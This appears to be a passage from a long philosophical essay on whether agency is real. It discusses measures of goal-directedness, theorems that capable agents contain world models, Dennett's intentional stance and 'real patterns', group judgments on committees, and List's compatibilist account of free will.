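Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and that goes toward it 80% of the time. Let cheese be worth +1 and no cheese −1. The formula predicts the mouse best when β is ln 2, because the odds of going toward the cheese are then e^(2 ln 2), or 4 to 1, as they should be. The average of ln P is

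0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and so does any system that can't affect whether it gets the cheese. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

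A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β at −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that avoiding cheese so consistently is just as unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could make such scores negative.

### When the score misleads

The score depends on the conditions in which we measure it. On the icy grid, where the cheese is usually on the right, a clockwork mouse whose wheels have jammed so that it always turns right would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that steps right to get cheese. If we moved the cheese to the left, the clockwork mouse would still score 0.69, this time for avoiding the cheese, unless we used the version with negative scores. Kenton and colleagues' test would easily distinguish the two mice. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure has this sort of weakness and suggest that one might fix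 it by measuring systems under changes like moving the cheese.

The best-scoring goal is also not always the one that produced the behaviour. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a simulated traveller crosses a windy 4-by-10 grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four, and used the best possible policy each time. The score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. When they searched for a utility function instead of using the actual goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The traveller always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one it was given predicted its moves better. An instrumentalist might accept the narrower goal as the right one to ascribe, but a realist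 will say that the measure has picked out the wrong goal.

The score also depends on which variables we choose. If we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the falling stone maximises some function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern something other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. But if we don't measure what a system really pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as how much evidence of goals the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

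The calculation requires trying out other policies in the same surroundings, so observing the system isn't enough. It may also take far too long for a complicated system.

### Reading a model off an agent's decisions

A mouse that adjusts correctly to every change in the ice and the cheese seems to know a good deal about both. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two match in structure. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* gives the popular version, that every good regulator must be or contain a model of its system.

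In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) think drawing this lesson from the theorem takes some imagination. Strictly, they say, the theorem shows only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and those responses may be trivial. If stepping right is always best, a mouse that always steps right is a perfect regulator, but its behaviour contains almost no information about the ice.

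Richens and Everitt avoid the trivial case by requiring the agent to do well after any change of a certain simple kind to its world, such as fixing a variable at some value or swapping its values, and after any random mixture of these changes. They assume that the agent makes one decision, that it knows what has been changed, and that its decision doesn't affect the parts of the world on which its success depends. We must also know its utility function, and the best decision must depend on how the world works. They prove that, in almost all such cases, we can work out from the agent's decisions alone how everything that affects its utility is causally connected, and with what probabilities.

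For example, suppose a woman wants to have an umbrella if and only if it rains, and it rains on 30% of days, so she normally leaves the umbrella at home. Now suppose a machine makes it rain with probability m and otherwise doesn't affect the weather, and that she knows this. The chance of rain is now m + 0.3(1 − m), which passes one half when m is 2/7, or about 0.29. If we see her start taking the umbrella at that point, we can use the equation to work out the 30%, even if we have never seen the weather. By repeating this with the wind fixed at different strengths, we could also find out how rain depends on wind.

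If the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible results, we get an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal connections. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions without first experimenting on them, she needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

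The icy mouse falls outside the theorem, because its step affects its position and its position affects its success. Richens and Everitt expected that they could extend the result to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, deals with agents whose actions change their surroundings and who can take on many goals, including ones that require a long series of steps. It concludes that an agent competent at enough of these goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each result.

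We again look for the point at which the agent switches. We ask a mouse that can understand complicated requests to step right 100 times, starting from the middle each time, and let it choose in advance whether to aim for at most k slips or for more than k. If it slips a quarter of the time, a competent mouse will change its choice when k is about 25, so we can infer the probability of slipping from where it switches. The conclusion doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the next step. To get the cheese right away, a mouse needs to know which step is more likely to reach it, but not whether the chance is 70% or 99%. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds when an agent can't observe everything and when randomness is involved.

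These results are compatible with the finding that every system has many consistent interpretations. That finding concerns a single fixed policy and lets us invent both the goal and the surroundings. Richens and Everitt know the goal and vary the surroundings, which leaves us far less to invent. They also recover a model of the real surroundings, whereas older theorems of rational choice only show that a consistent agent behaves as if it had certain beliefs, which could be false.

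### Is the model in the agent?

Richens and Everitt prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that we could work out either one from the other. It doesn't follow that the agent ever does this, or that it represents its world.

Suppose the woman with the umbrella consults a long printed list of what to do for each setting of the rain machine. We can find the line at which the advice changes and calculate that it rains on 30% of days. But "30%" appears nowhere on the list, and she doesn't use it to decide. Whoever wrote the list may have used the figure, just as the designers of a thermostat know about heat. The list fails Ramsey's demand because we can explain everything she does as looking up a line and following it.

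A defender of internal models can reply that such lists are impossible in practice. If there are 20 two-valued variables, and each can be left alone or altered in three simple ways, there are about a trillion combinations, even before counting random mixtures. No brain or computer could store a separate answer for every mixture. A system of reasonable size that always got the answer right would almost certainly have to calculate it, and it is hard to see how it could do that without some internal states that corresponded to the causes in its world. This is a good argument, but it rests on limits of memory, not on the theorem. It also doesn't show how closely the internal states would resemble the model that we recover.

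To show that a system uses a model, we have to look inside the system and change something. Richens and Everitt describe a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to the positions of the pieces. When they altered the pattern, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in its training. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than its success at predicting moves, because the altered pattern could be wrong about the actual game and still guide the predictions.

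## A stockbroker seen by a perfect physicist: whether "agent" leaves out too much

A diagram in which a mouse steps, slips and gets its cheese leaves out the mouse's muscles, its nerves and every molecule in its body. Any description of a system as an agent leaves out this much detail. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, we say he thinks the price will rise and wants to make money, which omits nearly every physical fact about what happened. Perhaps we talk this way only because we can't keep track of the physical details.

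### The Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett considers an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians are so intelligent that they understand us as easily as an engineer understands a thermostat. They see particles rather than brokers and bids. They can predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the Dow Jones average, without ever ascribing a belief to anyone. If being an agent just means being easier to predict under the intentional stance, people seem to be agents for us but not for the Martians.

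Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They can predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate when he makes the call. But indefinitely many other movements would also have counted as ordering 500 shares, with much the same effect on the market. He could have used other fingers or other words, or someone else could have called. A Martian who doesn't see this can predict everything that happens but misses what it has in common with what might have happened instead. Similarly, someone who doesn't realise that many different devices could do the job of a car engine's spark plugs doesn't understand the engine.

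He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the phone, ask whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the human did none of these calculations.

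A Martian could presumably discover the pattern by calculating what would follow from each of a billion variations in the broker's movements and noticing that many led to the same result. The Martian would then have found the pattern Dennett says is there, so this is no objection to his view.

It is harder to say whether the pattern has anything to do with agency. Spark plugs can replace one another too, and nobody thinks they are agents. An order for shares also has the same effect if the clerk who types it in has no opinion about General Motors. What leads up to the order is better evidence. Dennett says that at some points what people do depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on their other differences. News of heavy losses at General Motors might stop the broker from buying, whether he read it in a newspaper or heard it over lunch. Ink on paper and sounds in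 a restaurant have little in common physically, but they can give him the same belief.

### Two complaints about summaries

According to the truncation objection, "agent" is a summary that discards too much detail to mark a real kind of thing. One of two readings of this objection is that "agent" is a shortcut for observers who lack the details, and that anyone who had them would stop using the word. The Martians illustrate this reading.

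The other is that the missing details matter, so the summary misleads us. The broker may have bought the shares partly because he slept badly, because he always copies the man at the next desk, or because his manager was watching. Someone who knew only that he wanted money and expected the price to rise would be surprised when he made the same purchase on a day he expected the price to fall.

In the post *Agency is not a natural kind (and why that might matter for alignment)*, SJ Beard makes an argument closer to the second complaint. For Beard, a natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is and not merely our interests. It should have a clear boundary or depend on a clear property that comes in degrees. Beard thinks agency has neither. People's actions come from a tangle of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and "agent" is a construct that helps us make sense of them.

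Beard's argument follows the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit imagined surgeons replacing his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. He would still be there if they replaced 1%, but not if they replaced them all. He thought that there was no sharp line in between, and that once we knew how much of his body and mind remained, asking "Is it still him?" would tell us nothing more. Beard suggests that questions about agency are likewise really questions about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" summarises the answers well enough when people deal with one another, but it could mislead us about other systems, such as AIs.

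Parfit thought that persons exist, and that their existence consists in facts about bodies, thoughts and experiences. If agency is similar, then the broker is an agent, and his being one consists in facts about how he forms beliefs, makes choices and responds to news. A realist can accept that, so the comparison supports less than one might expect.

Some readers replied that Beard had set the standard for natural kinds too high. If being useful in science is enough, agency may qualify as well as many other concepts in biology do. Beard partly concedes this, and suspects that "natural kind" isn't a natural kind either, because our interests help determine which boundaries seem clear to us.

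Readers also objected that much of the argument was aimed at an ideal of rationality. Beard had complained that people treat the perfect maximiser of a utility function as the real agent and everyone else as a poor imitation. That ideal can mislead. Suppose a woman has no preference between being a writer and being a lawyer, and a slightly higher salary for lawyers doesn't change this. A single number for each career can't represent her attitude, because if the numbers had been equal, the extra money would have made her prefer law. But she still has goals and acts on them. Beard agreed that these were claims about rationality, but thought that people often assume agents will inevitably seek to become rational.

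One of Beard's own examples is a problem for instrumentalists. The physicist Leo Szilard reportedly told Manhattan Project workers who had become too relaxed around enriched uranium to treat it like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice was useful, but uranium is not an agent, so instrumentalists have to say which kind of usefulness counts. Usefulness for prediction is the obvious candidate, since the advice made the workers more careful but added nothing to the physics of uranium.

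### Temperature and species

Many respectable concepts leave out almost all physical detail. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and its temperature is a single number that depends on their average energy of motion. Two litres of air at 20 degrees may have different arrangements of molecules, yet neither will warm the other. The Martians could follow every molecule without using the concept of temperature, but nobody thinks rooms are warm only for observers who can't track the molecules.

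Hallgren compares choosing a model of agency to choosing whether to use the theory of moving molecules or thermodynamics, the theory of heat and temperature. Physicists choose between these theories according to the scale they are studying, but they do not choose what the temperature is. The comparison is therefore also compatible with realism about agency.

The concept of temperature also has limits, since an exploding gas may have no single temperature. Dennett says something similar about people who are deceiving themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. There may be no fact about exactly what such a person believes, just as there may be no correct wiring diagram for an amplifier that has partly melted. But working amplifiers still have wiring diagrams, and there can still be facts about what people believe in ordinary cases.

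Species are perhaps a closer comparison, because biologists have no equivalent of a thermometer for them. The word "tiger" leaves out the differences between individual tigers. Biologists also use several definitions of a species, which sometimes disagree. The best-known one depends on which organisms can breed with each other, so it doesn't apply to *E. coli*, which reproduces by dividing. Nobody concludes from this that the difference between a tiger and an oak is a product of our interests. Definitions of "agent" might likewise disagree about a slime mould but agree that the broker is an agent and a stone is not.

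McCarthy had a general reply to demands for sharp boundaries. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he complained that critics unfairly destroy concepts such as belief by requiring a test that works in every possible state of the world. He thought these concepts have meaning only within approximate theories.

### A thousand cells

These comparisons show that a summary can leave out a great deal and still describe something real, but they don't give us a test for when it does. Dennett (1991) proposes one in *Real Patterns*. A pattern exists in some data if using it would let us describe the data in fewer bits than listing every item, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

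For example, take a row of 1,000 cells, each black or white. Listing them one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the row consists of ten black cells, ten white cells, ten black cells and so on, we can state this rule instead, perhaps in 30 bits. If some cells break the rule, we have to add a list of exceptions. When a fraction f of the cells are exceptions, scattered at random, the most economical list takes about

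1,000 × [−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)] bits.

| Cells that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total, with 30 bits for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 111 |
| 10% | 469 | 499 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,030 |

At 1% noise, the rule saves almost nine tenths of the bits. At 10% it still saves about half, so a pattern can be real even with a hundred exceptions. At 50% the rule just adds 30 bits, because we still have to describe every cell. Someone might have produced that row by adding noise to the stripes, but by Dennett's test the stripes are no longer there.

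The saving also depends on how the exceptions are encoded. Giving the position of one exception takes about 10 bits, so writing out 100 positions would take about 1,000 bits and cancel the saving. Reducing the list to 469 bits requires a more efficient code. This is why Dennett's test requires only that a shorter description exist, not that we have found it.

Dennett answers the complaint that patterns are only for the ignorant with an example in which nobody lacks the details. He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours switched on stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off. Anyone who knows this rule and the current state of the grid can predict its whole future perfectly. Yet some groups of cells, called gliders, move across the grid and keep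 returning to the same shape, and in principle one could build a working computer out of such groups. A version that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

Such a computer could play chess. An observer who realised this could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating the state of a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. An observer who applied Conway's rule to every cell would never be wrong, but the pattern she used to predict the moves would be there for him too.

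McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that Dennett can separate real patterns from spurious ones. McAllister points out that we can divide any set of data into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, and that scientists often use several at once. For example, oceanographers measuring the height of the sea find a bulge at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys, which make the sea some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and which they attribute to variations in gravity. Tides, currents and winds produce smaller patterns. Oceanographers studying one of these patterns treat the others as part of the noise. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

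If he is right, the broker's beliefs and desires form a real pattern, but so do countless things that nobody would bother to describe. Being real would then not distinguish agents from other things, though this would not support the truncation objection, which says that the broker's pattern is unreal. Even on Dennett's stricter test, black and white stripes are a real pattern, and they have no goals, so the test can't be used to identify which patterns are agents.

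Millhouse (2021) proposes instead to test how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. Suppose someone claimed that the weather was playing chess, but needed a separate rule to translate each gust of wind into a move. The program would have to include all those rules, so it would be long and the weather would fail the test. Millhouse presents this view as more firmly realist than Dennett's.

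### When the exceptions are not noise

Dennett's test also helps answer the complaint that moods, habits and context matter. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown finds further order in what Jones calls noise, so his pattern is more accurate but takes more work. Dennett thinks both patterns are real if both men make money. Jones may even make more, because he can place more bets.

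Suppose again that 10% of the cells in the row break the rule, but that the exceptions occur only in every fifth cell, where the colour is equally likely to be right or wrong. Jones needs 469 bits for the exceptions. Brown needs only 200, one for each unpredictable cell, plus a few to say where those cells are. Brown's description is better, and Jones's summary did leave out something that mattered, but Brown still uses Jones's stripes.

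Moods often seem to add to an explanation based on goals without replacing it. A client who learns that the broker takes foolish risks after a bad night can predict him better, but she still needs to know what he wants and what he thinks about General Motors. Sometimes a missing detail does replace the goal. When a rat presses a lever out of habit, it does so whether or not it still wants the food, and adding the habit to an explanation based on that desire would give the wrong prediction. We therefore have to find out case by case whether "agent" misleads. The answer also depends on how much we try to predict. Dennett admits that the intentional stance can't predict a trader's exact purchases, but thinks we can use it to predict with great confidence that he won't buy utilities today.

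The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett agrees that this might happen, and that a description of every neuron would explain much of what we now treat as noise. But that description might be so cumbersome that hardly anyone would use it.

Dennett's view has an awkward consequence. Jones and Brown might interpret the same woman, Ella, differently, predict her equally well overall, and still disagree about a matter of life and death. Each would treat his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs. This concedes a lot to instrumentalism about what Ella believes and wants, but less about whether she is an agent, since both men treat her as one. Dennett leaves it to others to decide whether to call his view instrumentalism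 or realism.

### Does agency fade as prediction improves?

A more radical version of the shortcut complaint is that agency is nothing but our failure to predict. A beginner at a video game sees cunning opponents, while an expert who knows exactly when they will jump sees a routine. Someone whose computer keeps losing her work may shout at it as if it were out to get her, while the programmer looks for a bug. People used to see gods in the weather. On this view, we would be mere automata to anyone who could predict us completely.

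This has some truth as a description of how people react, but it seems wrong as an account of agency. A roulette wheel is hard to predict, yet few people take it for an agent. A defender could answer that we understand the wheel because we know the odds, and that agency appears only when we can't even give odds. But many agents are easy to predict, often because we know what they want. A mother who hears her baby crying will almost certainly go to see what is wrong.

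The video game expert may see her opponents as robotic partly because they keep making the same losing move, and not only because she can predict them. She would be less inclined to call a strong player a robot, even if she understood his plan well enough to foresee each step. The weak players' failure to change what isn't working is a fact about them rather than about her.

Suppose a tornado seems to chase a man whichever way he runs. We might discover that his movements disturb the air and draw the tornado after him, and we would then stop suspecting that it was hunting him. We might instead discover that someone was steering it. Either discovery would let us predict the tornado better, but only the first would explain the chase without an agent, so whether we still see an agent depends on which explanation we find rather than on how well we can predict.

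### Three opinions and a committee

The truncation objection assumes that we learn more by looking at the parts. A committee is a good test, because its parts are people whose opinions we can list. Suppose three members of a museum committee have to decide whether to buy a painting. The museum's rules require them to buy it if and only if it is genuine (p) and the museum can afford it (q).

| | Genuine (p) | Affordable (q) | Buy (p and q) |
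|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. Most members think the painting is genuine, and most think the museum can afford it, yet most reject the purchase that follows from these two opinions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions, gives all members equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way.

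The committee therefore needs some other procedure. If it votes separately on whether the painting is genuine and whether it is affordable, and lets the decision follow, it will buy the painting, although Ben and Carla both think it shouldn't. In another committee, Ana might have the same opinions while Ben and Carla both think the painting is an affordable fake. The members' votes on buying it would still be yes, no and no, but the same procedure would lead this committee to reject it. So we can't work out what a committee will do from what its members think it should do. We can explain the first committee's purchase by saying that it judged the painting genuine and affordable, even though only one of its members did.

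Someone who knew all the members' answers and the procedure for combining them could work out the committee's judgment, just as the Martians could work out the closing share prices. But a list of the members' views on the purchase would not be enough, because it would leave out the procedure. List and Pettit think that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgments and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them.

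Describing the committee as a single agent can mislead too. Suppose it votes first on whether the painting is genuine and then on whether to buy it. It will vote yes and then no, and to be consistent it must conclude that the museum can't afford the painting, although a majority of its members think it can. The committee's "belief" about the museum's finances therefore depends on the order of the votes, which anyone hoping to change its mind would need to know.

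### Who is the modeller?

Instrumentalists face a different objection. If describing the broker as an agent is useful, it must be useful to someone, perhaps a client. The client makes predictions, has interests and chooses between descriptions, so she seems very much like an agent herself. If she is an agent only because someone else finds it useful to describe her that way, we can ask what makes that person an agent, and the explanation either never ends or becomes circular.

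An instrumentalist can't easily explain what an agent is without mentioning whoever finds the concept useful. One could reply that every abstraction has this problem, including rocks and the *Odyssey*, but we can say that a rock is a lump of minerals without mentioning anyone who uses the word "rock".

Dennett argues that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves. The Martian in the prediction contest wants to win and believes that the car will arrive, so it already has the concepts it was supposed to do without. This seems right, and it means that anyone who raises the question treats at least herself as an agent, though it doesn't explain what makes her one.

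A better answer is to remove the modeller from the definition. According to "Real Patterns", a pattern exists if there is a shorter description, even if nobody ever finds it. Comparing the lengths of two descriptions requires a code, but nobody has to use the code. This breaks the circle, but it also replaces "useful to us" with a mathematical relation between a system and its possible descriptions, which a realist would gladly accept.

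We could also explain the modeller physically. The world would need enough regularity for a small part of it to contain a rough model of the rest. We would then look for something that lasts, uses energy to maintain itself and its model, and acts on the model. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that we can understand human learning as extracting real patterns from sensory input. If so, we can describe how the broker's client comes to model him without first assuming that she is an agent. This account isn't circular either, but it makes her a modeller because of something inside her, and an instrumentalist would have to explain why the same sort of fact couldn't make her an agent.

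Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, accepts that one agent has to come before physics. She argues that to do physics, we first need to know what a theory of physics is and how to tell a true one from a false one, and that this requires an agent who holds hypotheses and could act in different ways. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, therefore starts from one agent's viewpoint. That agent's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside and need not mention any agent. All other agents emerge from this basic description, as rocks do. They are programs that the universe is running and that score highly on a certain mathematical measure.

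Any claim about which programs the universe is running is still a belief of the first agent, so the account always depends on an agent. But Kosoy thinks different agents in the same universe could probably agree about which programs are running, which would make other agents objective in a sense. Her answer is clear about where the circularity ends. But it may show only that we need the concept of an agent to investigate the world, not that agents are among its basic ingredients. A theory of how stars form also needs someone to hold it, even though stars were forming long before anyone existed.

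## A committee member voting: the comparison with free will

Ana, the museum committee member who thinks the painting is genuine and affordable, raises her arm to vote for buying it. With enough information, a physicist could trace the movement back through her muscles and nerves to the state of her brain when the chair called the vote, and from there to the state of the world before she was born. The word "choice" would not appear in this account, which raises the question of whether Ana had a choice.

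A complete physical description of the meeting would not include the words "free" or "agent", yet we rely on both. Colleagues who know Ana's opinions can predict her vote. The chair would not count a muscle spasm as a vote, and a court treats a planned killing differently from harm done by a sleepwalker. The truncation objection to agency therefore resembles an older objection to free will, that people seem free only to those who don't know the physics. Christian List, whose theorem with Pettit concerned committees like Ana's, has spent years answering that older objection. In Scientific American's *Free Will Is Real*, he says we can think of people as heaps of interacting particles or as intentional agents, and that only the first way leaves little room for free will.

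### Three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses the example of raising his own arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He thinks such an act is free if the person meets three conditions. She must be an intentional agent, able to pursue goals based on beliefs and desires. She must have alternative possibilities, meaning she could do more than one thing. And she must have causal control, meaning her intention, or some other state of mind, makes the difference to what she does.

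List (2019), in *The naturalistic case for free will part 2*, takes each condition to be necessary for free will and the three together to be sufficient. Tomatoes and armchairs are not candidates for free will because they are not agents. On this account, Ana must be an agent and also meet the other two conditions to have free will.

The second condition is hard to reconcile with determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes determinism as the claim that facts about the past, together with the laws of nature, determine everything that happens. Compatibilists believe free will can exist even if determinism is true. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

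Some compatibilists say that free will doesn't require alternatives. Others say that Ana could have voted "no" in the sense that she would have done so if she had tried. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) argues that this second condition is too weak. Someone with a deep obsession may be psychologically incapable of trying to do anything other than what he does. He might still succeed if he tried, but we wouldn't say that he was able to do otherwise. List therefore requires that it really be possible for Ana to vote "no", and has to explain how it could be possible in a deterministic world.

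### Two brain states and one state of mind

Suppose Ana's brain could be in either of two physical states, *a* or *b*, when the chair calls the vote. The states differ only in the timing of a few nerve impulses, and she believes and wants the same things in both. Under the laws of physics, however, the two states lead to different votes.

| Brain state at the start | State of mind at the start | Half a second later | What she does |
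|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Thinks the painting is genuine and affordable, has not yet formed an intention | Intends to vote "yes" | Raises her arm |
| *b* | Thinks the painting is genuine and affordable, has not yet formed an intention | Intends to vote "no" | Keeps her arm down |

List calls a world deterministic if any two possible histories that are the same up to some moment stay the same afterwards. The two physical histories in the table differ from the start, so they are consistent with determinism. But if we describe only Ana's state of mind, the histories start out the same and then diverge. If the rest of her psychological past was also the same, that past is compatible with either vote. List says both votes are then "agentially" possible, although only one is physically possible given the exact state of her brain.

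This works only because different physical states can produce the same state of mind. If σ is the function that takes each physical state to the state of mind it produces, then σ(*a*) = σ(*b*), even though *a* and *b* lead to different acts. If every state of mind were produced by exactly one physical state, physical determinism would imply psychological determinism.

List argues that we should use the psychological description when we ask what someone can do. He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who held that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. We can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of our bank balance. When a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, she means something like "in view of his capacities as an agent". If she meant "in view of every physical fact leading up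 to the crime", the answer in a deterministic world would always be no.

Alternatives of this kind are very common. If we know only that a coin is spinning in the air, it could land heads or tails, even if its exact speed and angle determine which. List notes that his model can also explain how chance arises in a deterministic world. Ana's case must therefore be a choice, rather than a matter of chance like the coin's, because Ana is an agent with reasons for preferring one outcome. So we can't use alternative possibilities to explain what an agent is, because we need to know that something is an agent before we can call its alternatives choices.

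### Are the alternatives real?

In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) compare Ana's situation to a video game. The player sees the same scene whichever of two states the code is in, and thinks she could bring about either of two outcomes. But the code is in the first state, which leads to only one of them. If she found this out, they say, she would be right to conclude that she had no real alternative. Similarly, Ana's brain was in state *a*, so she was always going to vote "yes". Cyr and Gilley think the other vote seems possible only because the psychological description leaves out the information that would rule it out.

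Their objection develops Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. Nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, these together entail that Ana votes "yes". So nobody, including Ana, has any choice about that either. Compatibilists have traditionally replied that if she had voted "no", either the past or the laws would have been slightly different. Cyr and Gilley argue that List also has to let one of these vary, but that he never explains why we should allow it.

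List replies that the consequence argument makes a category mistake by mixing physical facts with claims about what a person can do. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, points out that people mix them all the time. For example, someone can truly say that she can help contain a virus but cannot prevent its mutations, which are physical events. Birch then adds to van Inwagen's argument the premise that Ana has no choice about how states of mind depend on physical states. The early state of the universe, the laws and this dependence together entail her vote. A compatibilist can still avoid the conclusion by saying that something physically impossible, given the past, may be possible for a person, but Birch doubts that many compatibilists would want to say this.

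He also objects that List's definition of agential possibility holds only the psychological past fixed, so it assumes what an incompatibilist denies. This seems right. The table shows how compatibilism could be true, but not that it is true. It does show that we can't infer from deterministic physics that people's states of mind determine what they do.

Cyr and Gilley's charge that the alternatives only reflect ignorance is less convincing. Someone who knew that Ana's brain was in state *a* could still say, correctly, that her opinions did not determine her vote. That is a fact about Ana, just as it is a fact about the air in a room that its temperature doesn't determine where each molecule is. List and his critics can still dispute whether this fact is enough to make her free. He can appeal to what judges ordinarily mean by "could", and they can reply that judges don't ordinarily consider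 determinism.

List says he would have to give up the claim that people have alternative possibilities, and therefore free will, if psychologists found a theory on which a person's state of mind and surroundings always fixed what she did next. He thinks this unlikely, because research on genes, upbringing and education rarely explains more than part of the differences in how people behave.

### "I can do no other"

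In Ana's second history, she keeps her arm down even though she thinks the painting is genuine and affordable, in which case the museum's rules require the committee to buy it. If her state of mind is compatible with this, her "yes" may seem to have been a fluke.

List replies that we should distinguish what is possible for someone from what is rational for her. Economists do this when they identify a consumer's options and then work out which one she has most reason to take. Both votes are possible for Ana, but only one fits her opinions, so she can vote "yes" for good reasons even though she could have voted "no".

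Martin Luther, the sixteenth-century church reformer, is the standard test case for this answer. When the authorities asked him to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, he reaffirmed it and allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." In *Elbow Room*, Dennett accepts that Luther couldn't have done otherwise, but argues that we regard his choice as free because it was fully his own. Dennett concludes that free will doesn't require alternatives, although in some later writings he looks for a sense in which people have them even in a deterministic world.

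List thinks that Luther could have renounced his views, but only by betraying his values, which he was unwilling to do. *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz 2011) separates the requirement that an agent could have acted otherwise from the requirement that he endorse what he does. Luther met both, but he had no second option that he could also have endorsed.

List is probably right about what Luther meant, since "I can't" often means "I won't, given what I care about". But suppose Luther's convictions were so strong that he was psychologically unable to renounce them. List would have to say that he was not free, though he seems no less free than a man who might have given way. Dennett's view handles this case better, but it has more trouble with compulsions. Someone who compulsively washes his hands also can't do otherwise, and we don't think he is free. Dennett would need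 to explain the difference by saying that the compulsion isn't the man's own in the way that Luther's convictions were.

List does not think that being predictable makes people less free. He dislikes alcohol and never orders it in restaurants. His friends could predict this, but he could still order wine.

### What is left for the intention to do?

List's third condition requires that Ana's intention make the difference to her act. This involves two claims about what would have happened in other circumstances:

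1. If Ana had not intended to vote "yes", she would not have raised her arm.
2. If Ana had intended to vote "yes" in other, similar circumstances, she would have raised her arm.

If the chair had called the vote ten seconds later, or Ana had sat one seat to the left, the same intention would presumably still have raised her arm. The knee-jerk reflex fails the first test because the knee jerks regardless of what the patient intends.

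The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that intentions can't cause anything if they are distinct from the physical states they depend on. Ana's intention depends on a particular pattern of activity in her brain. That pattern is already sufficient to raise her arm. The intention is not the same thing as the pattern, because other patterns could have produced the same intention. So the intention contributes nothing to raising her arm. If Kim is right, his argument is as much a problem for agency as for free will, because Davidson's account of action also says that people's reasons cause what they do.

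List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else pecks at a crimson target. Being crimson was sufficient for the peck, because everything crimson is red. But the target's being red made the difference, not its being crimson, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

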